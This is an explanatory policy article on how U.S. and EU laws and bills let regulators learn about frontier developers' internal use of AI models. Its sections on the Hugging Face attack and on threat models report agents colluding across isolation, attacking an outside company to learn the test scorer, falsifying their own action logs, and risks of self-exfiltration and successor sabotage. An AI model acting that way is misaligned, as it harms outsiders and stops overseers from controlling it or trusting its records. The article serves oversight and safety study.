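# Proposals to give regulators information about the internal deployment of frontier AI models

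## What internal deployment is and what regulators can be told about it

Internal deployment, or internal use, is the use of an AI model for real work inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company also releases the model. The companies that build the most capable models use them to write software, run experiments and prepare training data, often for weeks or months before customers have access. Most AI laws impose duties when a model is released, so regulators learn a good deal about products but relatively little about what the same models did before release, or about models that are never released. From 2024 to 2026, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union proposed several powers to get regulators this information, and enacted some of them.

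The measures mostly concern frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are companies that train models using more computation than a legal threshold, usually 10^26 operations.

### From training run to release

A frontier model starts as a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's weights (the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output). The developer first trains the model on a very broad body of data, then refines it with further rounds of training, saving snapshots along the way. Staff test these snapshots by measuring what the model can do, looking for dangerous abilities, and attacking its safeguards to see whether they hold. Outside evaluators sometimes take part in the testing.

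Internal deployment begins once an AI system performs tasks and produces value for the organisation, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). A tool that engineers are still building is in development, and testing a model does not yet count as deploying it.

That line is hard to find in practice, because models start doing useful work before their development ends. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite two examples from developers' own statements. OpenAI has said that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic has said that its staff widely used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, during the later stages of that model's own development. On Kwon and Casper's criterion, an engineer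 who asks an unfinished model to repair the code that trains it has already deployed it, even if nobody at the company decided to do so.

Internal models also do not come in distinct versions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that companies work with short-lived variants and experimental alterations. Each change may look trivial, but together they produce a system notably riskier than the one the safety team assessed.

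Acharya and Delaney (2025), in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, describe the internal period as lasting months. In the best-known case, OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023. Delaney and colleagues think the period has since shortened, and cite three weeks of testing for GPT-5. But that figure measures how long METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to the model, and they acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI's own testing may have run longer. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. These cases show that the internal period can be long enough to matter, but they are too few, and measured too differently, to establish a trend.

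After releasing a model, the company continues to use it internally, often in a version that customers never get. Definitions of internal deployment start to differ over this continued use.

### Whose definition?

Early papers define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues use this definition in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) extends it to models as well as systems, and Kwon and Casper adopt nearly the same wording.

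Charnock and colleagues would not limit internal deployment to models used exclusively inside the company. For most purposes, they argue, it makes no difference whether outsiders can use the model too. A government that wants to know how much autonomy a company gives its models, or what controls it places on them, wants to know this about released models as well. They define a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for "privileged tasks", which shape the company's research, development or operating infrastructure: AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining core systems. They would keep a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that only the developer can use. Outsiders have never been able to measure the abilities of these models, so they can hardly judge how much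 damage a thief could do with one.

The IAPS guide uses an intermediate definition of internal deployment, which covers unreleased models as well as internal deployments of released models with enhanced capabilities, expanded access or reduced safety filters.

Some cases show what turns on the choice:

- An unreleased model that writes training code is internal deployment for everyone.
- An unreleased model that drafts marketing copy fits the "exclusively" definition and the IAPS one. It falls outside the Charnock definition, because marketing is not a privileged task.
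- A released model that staff use, with no added access, to evaluate another model is a privileged use for Charnock and colleagues. IAPS would leave it out, and so would a strict reading of "exclusively".

The dispute is perhaps smaller than Charnock and colleagues suggest. Kwon and Casper define the deployment of a *system*, which can mean a model together with its tools, permissions and instructions. One of their opening examples is Claude Code, a product Anthropic sells, set up to work on a company's private code. A released model in a private configuration could therefore be an exclusively internal system. But if a legislator applied "exclusively" to the model instead, one public release would put every internal version outside the definition. The task-based definition avoids that problem, but it leaves out some internal uses that worry Kwon and Casper, such as analysing users' private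 behaviour to make a service more engaging.

A law can cover internal deployment even if its definition of "deploy" excludes it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. But it also requires a developer's published safety framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally.

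### How internal versions differ

Developers train a public model to refuse harmful requests, and add content filters and usage limits. Inside the company, staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They can have good reasons for this. For example, a safety team that wants to find out how much a model could help someone with dangerous biology needs to see its answers, and refusals would hide them. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic gave participants in a virology trial a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview, and compared their work with that of people who had an older model or no model. The same version would also be very useful to a malicious employee.

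The permissions given to internal and customer-facing models differ at least as much. Customers use a model through an interface that limits what it can do and logs what it does. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal system may be allowed to read the company's private code, write to experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Delaney and colleagues add access to model weights, security controls and the pipelines that test models for safety. An internal model may therefore be able to alter the systems that will train its successor, or the tests its successor must pass. Employees can also often rewrite the standing instructions that govern the model's behaviour, which ordinary customers cannot do.

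It is hard to establish how common these arrangements are. Stix and colleagues call their account of internal safeguards and permissions speculative, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, found that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". The firmest details come from documents that developers chose to publish, many of them Anthropic's. This evidence would not show whether a company that publishes little is doing anything unusual.

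At least some developers also apply safeguards to their internal models. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an outsider with access, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities that the company had missed.

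### Five information powers

Outsiders learn about released products because customers complain, researchers run tests, journalists write about them and competitors look for weaknesses. Internal use produces none of this information, as Kwon and Casper observe, so a regulator depends on what the company discloses or on a legal right to find out.

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a company could disclose into four categories: what its internal models can do, what staff use them for, what safety measures apply to them, and who inside the company governs their use. A regulator might learn, for instance, whether agents typically run for minutes or for days without human steering, and what share of the changes to a training pipeline a human expert reviews.

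An information power is a regulator's legal power to receive, demand or inspect information that a company holds. The proposals of 2024 to 2026 contain five kinds:

- A periodic report gives the regulator, at fixed intervals, the developer's account of the risks of its own use of its models and of its safeguards.
- Prior notice obliges the developer to tell the regulator before it puts a model to wide internal use, and may come with a standstill, a period in which that rollout may not begin.
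- An incident report tells the regulator, within hours or days, that something serious has gone wrong.
- A demand lets the regulator require particular documents or data, or access to a model.
- Inspection lets officials examine the developer's premises, systems and records for themselves.

The developer chooses the wording of reports and notices. Charnock and colleagues, who favour reporting, admit that a company could understate its risks if no outsider can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record can later embarrass the company. A demand or an inspection gives officials some means of checking, but it takes more of the company's staff time and leaves the company more exposed.

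### Laws and bills, 2024 to 2026

The United States has no general federal duty to give regulators this information. A CNA explainer from September 2026 found no broad requirement that AI developers disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. States have acted first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes that law as the inspiration for similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, WXXI News reported in October 2026.

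| Measure | Date | Jurisdiction | Receiving authority | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department reporting rule | September 2024 | US, federal | Bureau of Industry and Security | Not in force; President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | August 2024 | California | Attorney General | Dead; Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
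| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act 2024, Code July 2025 | European Union | AI Office | In force; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025; the Code covers signatories only |
| SB 53 | September 2025 | California | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley-Blumenthal) | September 2025 | US, federal | Department of Energy | Bill, not law |
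| RAISE Act | December 2025 | New York | Department of Financial Services | Law, not yet in effect |
| SB 315 | 2025–26 session | Illinois | State authorities | State framework on the SB 53 model |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | US, federal | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Bill, under revision |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | August 2026 | US, federal | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Bill, not law |

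The federal Hawley-Blumenthal proposal would set up a compulsory testing programme, Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* when the two senators unveiled it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) is much narrower and works through voluntary testing agreements. It targets automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces later ones. According to MeriTalk, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the federal government, would do the monitoring.

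The FRONTIER Act is the one proposal still being revised. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties in several areas, including incident reporting. On 19 November, its co-sponsor Lori Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand. The full revised text had not appeared by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

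If Congress does not pass a federal bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, see a mandate to act on AI but no settled plan. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects bills on frontier model safety but warns that their scope and timing are uncertain because the other party holds the White House.

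## Why safety researchers want regulators to see internal use

The argument for these powers has four premises:

1. Developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them.
2. Inside the company, the models have access and freedom that customers' versions lack.
3. A model can do serious harm at this stage.
4. Users, journalists and outside researchers cannot see what it is doing.

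If all four premises are true, legal duties that begin at release come too late. Developers' own statements support the first two, so most of the disagreement is about the third. The conclusion also assumes that a regulator who knew about internal use could do something useful with the knowledge.

### Why testing before release may come too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, makes an early version of the argument. At the time, developers' safety policies and the work of outside evaluators, including METR, concentrated on testing models before their public release. That approach suits cars and toys, because the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, and METR describes three ways this could happen before release.

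Three kinds of harm could occur before a model reaches a safety test run just before release. First, someone could steal the model's weights and do harm with them. A company can end misuse by switching off access, but it has to keep guarding a model worth stealing even if nobody at the company uses it. Second, employees could misuse the model in secret, for ideological or practical reasons. Third, the model could pursue goals that its developers did not intend. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside hardware, or persuade or coerce people into helping it.

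METR wanted companies to forecast what future models will be able to do and to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest. It also asked them to secure a model's weights before developing a more powerful model, monitor internal use, and publish their policies for deciding when to scale up. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would give the public some assurance that companies follow those policies.

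These are mostly requests to companies. METR compared AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before deployment, but it did not specify what information a regulator should receive. It also conceded that openness can conflict with security, because keeping a model's existence secret gives the model some protection. Three months later, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposed more specifically that developers whose AI agents do much of the research should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks.

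### Apollo's two scenarios

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues discuss the subject at greater length in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an April 2025 primer from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They start from forecasts by AI companies and independent experts that AI systems may match or surpass human abilities by 2030. The companies that build such systems will be the first to use them, so many of the benefits and risks will appear first inside those companies. They are most worried about two scenarios.

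In one scenario, a company loses control of its AI through automated research. It uses a model to help build later models, without realising that the model's aims differ from the company's. If a successor inherits the problem and is more capable, the company has reason to give it more of the work, and people then check a smaller share of what goes into each generation. The model doesn't need to escape, because the company has given it the access it needs.

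In the other scenario, the models may do exactly what they are told, and the danger comes from the people in charge of them. A company automates its research, pulls far ahead of its competitors, and keeps the results to itself. Normally a company has to hire many people and sell many products to become this powerful, and outsiders notice. Automated research could weaken both signals. A few people might then gain great economic power, and perhaps political power, before any government realised it had something to respond to.

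The paper also examines more than 20 legal texts that could apply to internal deployment and concludes that governance of it "appears absent". The EU's Code of Practice, SB 53 and the RAISE Act came later, so that conclusion is now out of date, at least as a description of the written rules. Kwon and Casper reviewed the newer measures in January 2026 and found a circular problem, because overseeing internal systems requires information that only oversight could compel companies to disclose.

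*AI Behind Closed Doors* ends with five recommendations:

- Companies should look for scheming in their internal models, meaning the covert pursuit of a model's own aims, and have ways to control it.
- They should set rules for who may use the models, and for what.
- They should set up internal bodies to oversee that use.
- They should share selected information about internal deployment with chosen outsiders, including governments.
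- They should plan with governments for disasters.

Only the fourth resembles a power to require information, and it doesn't specify how much a government could require. Regulators in some other industries get more information. Kwon and Casper point out that the US nuclear regulator has on-site inspectors with live monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

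### Theft, sabotage and national security

Acharya and Delaney argue that internal models may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, hacking and biotechnology, which makes them valuable to foreign states. They think the industry's present security is probably too weak to keep those states out. Their argument does not depend on AI reaching human level by 2030.

They also warn that a model with harmful tendencies might run rogue copies of itself on company servers ("internal rogue deployment"), leak itself outside the company ("self-exfiltration"), or corrupt the development of later models ("successor sabotage"). They expect these dangers in the future and do not claim that any have already occurred. They propose, among other things, more government evaluations of internal systems and intelligence support for the companies. The intelligence support gives developers a reason to cooperate,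 since a government that knows what a company has built can better warn it about who wants to steal it.

Delaney expands on the theft argument in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). A rival who steals a model after its public release is still months behind, so to reach the front, the rival has to steal the internal version. AI companies have already had security failures. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Neither case involved a known theft of a frontier model's weights, so they show that ordinary security mistakes happen, but not that a state could steal a model.

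The newest contribution is from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, treat AI research agents as a present security problem. These agents have the access of a company insider, so someone who compromised one could subtly influence the AI systems that the company develops next. The authors also find that no systematic reporting exists on three things:

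- what share of AI research is automated;
- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems direct;
- how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI systems had.

That is useful for the debate over regulators' powers to get information because it turns a general complaint about secrecy into a short list of numbers they could ask for.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in made it much harder to doubt the third premise on the grounds that no model under an AI company's internal control had seriously affected anyone outside the company.

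METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent account. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, using several models, including an internal one, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

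Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to METR. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but went ahead with it.

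The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. This finding is relevant to any regulator who relies on a company's logs.

The attack supports the third premise fairly directly, because it harmed an outside company and involved no product release. Its bearing on the fourth is less straightforward, because an outsider noticed the attack before the developer understood what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

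But Hugging Face could see only the part of the incident that reached its own systems. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that before the review, people believed one or two agents were responsible. Only people inside OpenAI could see the message board and the failed isolation. The premise should therefore allow that outsiders can sometimes observe the harm, though not what led to it, and only when it is too late to prevent.

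Investigators who depend on a company for their next invitation have a reason to be tactful that an official with legal powers would not have. OpenAI invited the three investigators in for a total of six days, agreed the scope with them and could redact non-public information. METR praises OpenAI's openness and reports no important redactions beyond those it describes. It also admits that its staff worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

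### From a test to everyday work

Kwon and Casper's definition of deployment excludes testing, so the best-known incident in this debate, which happened during a test, is not an example of internal deployment by that definition. The test also differed from ordinary internal use, which may limit how much we can learn from it. The agents had orders to hack something, unlike an agent that fixes training code. The impossible tasks gave them an unusual reason to cheat, and few everyday jobs involve so many agents working on similar problems at once.

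Everyday use is more dangerous in another respect. Companies try hardest to contain a model during testing, but in everyday use they deliberately give it access to code and infrastructure, so it has less to break out of. Engineers probably also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary work all the time without knowing it. The attack therefore seems to be good evidence that capable agents can evade isolation and cooperate in ways their developer did not plan, but poor evidence of how often agents misbehave during ordinary work.

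In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides better evidence on everyday agents, and it examines companies instead of particular releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they plausibly had the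 ability and motive to start a minimal one. METR did not report that agents had taken over anything, and a small rogue deployment is much less serious than the loss of control Apollo describes. But the finding concerns agents working inside companies several months before the Hugging Face attack.

METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The July attack was therefore not unique, but the count doesn't measure how common such behaviour is, because nobody outside the companies knows how many agent runs produced the 44 incidents.

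### How much AI research do AI systems do?

Both of Apollo's scenarios depend on automated AI research, and companies say they have already automated some of it. Kwon and Casper report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, with human supervision. OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

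Anthropic reports that the share was under 1% in February, so the rise was very fast. The company also says it used its own models to make the ratings. No outsider has an equivalent figure to check Anthropic's against.

AI can also lead a substantial share of research work while speeding up research only modestly. If AI systems did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the speed, they would have to eliminate half of the working time. This calculation is rough because it treats Anthropic's percentage as a share of working time and leaves out any help that AI gives with the other 74%.

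The evidence on speed is more modest. Anthropic finds no sustained twofold acceleration. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Sarma and colleagues write that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

Experts disagree about what this means. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the ABC News article that people have used older models to help build newer ones for years, and that attempts to have models improve AI systems have brought minor gains without big creative leaps. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says the companies are much closer to such leaps and calls the project perhaps the worst idea in human history. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes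 the same disagreement, with some observers seeing the start of a feedback loop and others seeing people using tools.

On balance, the figures show that AI systems do a lot of the work inside these companies and that their role is growing, but they don't show a runaway process. This weakens Apollo's second scenario in particular, because a company would need a large and hidden lead to concentrate power in that way. The security argument is almost unaffected, because an agent with access to the training code can do damage whether or not it speeds up research.

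### Does the risk justify new powers?

A sceptic can accept most of this evidence and still object that it mainly describes a future danger. Thickstun sees present internal use as an extension of what programmers have always done, and governments do not normally require companies to report on their programming tools. The usual reply is that nobody can tell whether he is right without the numbers that Sarma and colleagues identify as missing. That is a good reason to collect the numbers, but a much weaker reason to send inspectors or stop a company from using its own model, because a risk is not necessarily large just because it is unknown. The case for those stronger powers needs support from incidents like the one in July.

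Delaney argues in AI Frontiers that without outside pressure the market produces too little security, even though no developer wants a rival to steal its model or an agent to sabotage its research. The strongest protections cost more than a single company would willingly pay, and they slow its work while less careful competitors press ahead. Some improvements, such as fixing shared software, benefit everyone, so each company would rather another paid for them. And a company that waits for a breach before it invests will find that good security takes a long time to build.

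This argument is persuasive on security spending, but it doesn't quite establish that companies will hide problems. After the July attack, OpenAI published a report and gave outsiders access, though the victim had already gone public by then. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI had still left some things undisclosed. Outsiders cannot know whether a developer would be as open about harm that stayed inside the company.

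Voluntary arrangements, such as METR's access to four major developers, have produced some of the best evidence available. But a company can refuse to take part or narrow the scope the next time, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer. A legal duty would therefore matter most for a developer that nobody has been able to examine.

Perhaps the hardest objection is that regulators would not know what to do with the information. METR's investigators were specialists who had over a thousand transcripts and spent roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Even so, they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An official who receives a few pages of summary will understand much less.

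Delaney and colleagues want a developer to write a risk report whenever it internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, and to argue in it that the deployment is safe. The developer would have to make that argument even if the official reading it cannot check every step, but it would still choose the evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that assessing internal use meaningfully often requires direct access to a developer's systems and practices. If that is right, a regulator that receives only written reports will often be unable to tell whether a safety argument is sound.

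## Which developers and which internal uses a law covers

A regulator can judge a developer's safety argument only if a law entitles it to see one. Each law or bill must specify which companies it covers and which of their activities trigger a duty. A company that is not covered, or whose activities do not trigger a duty, does not have to give the regulator any information, however capable its internal models are.

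### Computing power and revenue

Under California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold, so the law can apply to it before the model is finished.

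Most duties concerning internal use bind only a "large frontier developer", which must also have had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited the required safety framework to large developers and required a lighter transparency report from smaller ones. New York's RAISE Act, as a State Senate bill rewrote it in 2026, uses the same two thresholds but applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

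The revenue threshold exempts start-ups, but it is poorly suited to internal deployment. Revenue comes mostly from customers, and money from investors does not normally count, so a company that only uses its models internally may have no revenue. A well-funded laboratory could therefore train a model with more than 10^26 operations, use it internally for a year, and still not be "large". California's vetoed SB 1047 used a different second test, which required the computing for a model's training to cost at least $100 million and would therefore cover a laboratory with no sales.

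Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describe problems with the computing threshold itself. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to the computing it used while answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training computation is also hard to count, because lawmakers have to decide whether to include failed runs, the computing that produced synthetic training data, and the running of a model that keeps learning while people use it.

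One of their puzzles concerns a developer that uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Under SB 53, the company would remain a frontier developer because of the first model, but the duties concern its frontier models, and the successor isn't one. The law only encourages companies to report incidents involving models below the threshold. Successful automated research could therefore leave a company's best internal model outside the law's requirements.

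### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which companies a law covers by their characteristics, such as annual spending on AI research or computing. American law already regulates financial firms and insurers this way, because their products change quickly. A covered company's duties can extend to everything it does that creates risk, including how it protects research secrets and whether it watches for insiders sabotaging its safety systems.

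This approach fits internal deployment well, since a company spends money on research whether or not it releases the result. It would also cover the efficient successor in the example above. However, it would miss a small firm that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. It would also need its own accounting rules, for instance to separate a company like Google's spending on AI research from its other spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep model-based rules but rely on them less.

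SB 53 is already something of a hybrid, because it combines a model threshold with a revenue threshold and regulates company procedures. Its coverage may also change, since California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027. The department must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the decisions the state faces in implementing the law.

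### "Deploy" and "extensively internally"

Two state laws, SB 53 and RAISE, and the federal FRONTIER Act all define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. The state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, so it does not have to publish one for a model it uses only internally.

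Both states add separate duties for internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The framework must also describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper suggest that it might refer to how long or how much staff use a model, how deeply the company has integrated it, or how far the company relies on its results. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions. A model that five hundred employees use to polish their emails would be in extensive use by headcount, while a single agent that checks every training run would be in extensive use by reliance, even if only two engineers interacted with it.

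Kwon and Casper treat this phrase as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations, but in SB 53 it affects only the review described in a company's framework. The periodic summaries that a company sends to the state concern catastrophic risk from "internal use", extensive or not, and the duty to report critical safety incidents also applies regardless of how extensive the use is. The vagueness therefore gives a company room to decide when it must stop and review its safeguards, but does not excuse it from reporting. The more important limit on the summaries is that they cover "any assessment" of risk, so a company that does few assessments has little to send the state.

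New York may be able to settle the meaning. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul criticised the original RAISE bill for lacking "adequate specificity" and agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments added California's undefined phrase to the bill, but they also gave the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the department could presumably define the phrase.

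The federal Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines covered developers broadly but deployment narrowly. As Kwon and Casper describe it, the bill binds anyone who develops an advanced AI system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Every such developer must take part in the testing programme and hand over materials on request. The bill also forbids a developer to deploy a system that has not complied, but it defines "deploy" as releasing the system outside the developer's custody. A company that uses its system only for its own research would arguably still have to take part, if that research counts as use in commerce, but the ban on deployment would give it no incentive to do so.

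SB 1047 avoided some of this difficulty by imposing duties before training began. According to a California State Assembly summary, developers would have had to create and implement a safety and security protocol by then, along with a means of shutting the model down. These duties would have applied even to a company with no plans to release its model.

### The EU's "own use"

The EU AI Act does not expressly mention internal deployment, so its coverage depends on interpretation. The most detailed analysis is by Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, which Apollo Research also summarised for a wider audience. His main argument runs as follows:

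1. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system "into service" in the Union, and its definition of that term includes supplying a system "for own use". A company that gives an internal coding agent to staff in its Paris office has therefore put a system into service, wherever the company is based.
2. The Act treats general-purpose AI models separately from systems, and applies to a model only once the provider has placed it on the market. Taken alone, this would leave internal models out.
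3. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, fills the gap. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

The third step could cover most of the internal models that matter, because a model needs tools and permissions before it can do much useful work, and adding them turns it into a system. Pistillo also suggests a more direct route, which is to read "placing on the market" as including use in the provider's own business. European Commission guidelines give this reading some support, since they list a model used for internal processes among their examples, but Pistillo doubts that it fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

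Two research exemptions in the EU AI Act could exclude internal models that it would otherwise cover. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that happen before a system goes on the market or into service. If using a system internally counts as putting it into service, this exemption ends when internal use begins. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and a developer might argue that automated AI research qualifies.

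Pistillo thinks it usually is not, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from product research. He draws the line by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can run at full production scale. Training a model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would then be scientific research, and finding ways to get more work out of the processors that train commercial models would be product research.

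The analogy is useful but fairly loose, as Pistillo accepts. Scientific research can be large in scale, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider. It is also a broader category in EU data protection law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work, and a developer would surely prefer that comparison. Purpose is no easier to judge than scale, because a finding from pure research may end up in the next commercial model.

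A more serious obstacle is another sentence in Recital 97, which lifts the obligations for models "in any case" where a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but does not answer it. He cannot easily dismiss it for being in a recital, since his third step relies on the same recital. An agent that builds a company's next commercial model is arguably essential to a product and so not exempt. A company that sells nothing has a better claim to the exemption, and outsiders are likely to know least about such a company.

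Kwon and Casper adopt Pistillo's reading, though they acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested. They also write that the detailed model reports under the EU's Code of Practice are due only when a company places a model on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office would mainly see the company's general safety framework. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed reports should be due as well.

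The Act also applies to foreign companies when people in the Union use a system's output, which could include research results that an American office sends to European colleagues. But Pistillo considers it unclear how regulators will interpret "in the Union", and he calls the application of the Act to internal deployment an open question.

### What a regulator has to know first

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these measures into three gaps. One is scope ambiguity, discussed in the preceding pages, which means that the laws do not make clear which internal uses they cover. The other two can make a law ineffective even if its wording is clear.

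The laws are written for products with stable versions, while small changes to an internal system add up. A company that fine-tunes a system every day may transform it within weeks without making any single change large enough to require a new disclosure. SB 53 and RAISE let the developer decide when it has modified a model enough to matter. The EU's Code of Practice names specific triggers, such as access to additional tools, but the provider still decides whether a change is material.

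The other gap is that regulators lack the information they need to establish jurisdiction over internal systems. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction before demanding information about it. For a purely internal system, jurisdiction depends on how much computation went into the model, what it can do and how the company uses it. Only the company knows these things, and the regulator cannot demand them until it has established jurisdiction. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code and model weights, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could run a highly capable system for years in breach of the bill without detection, unless an employee spoke out or the company eventually released the system.

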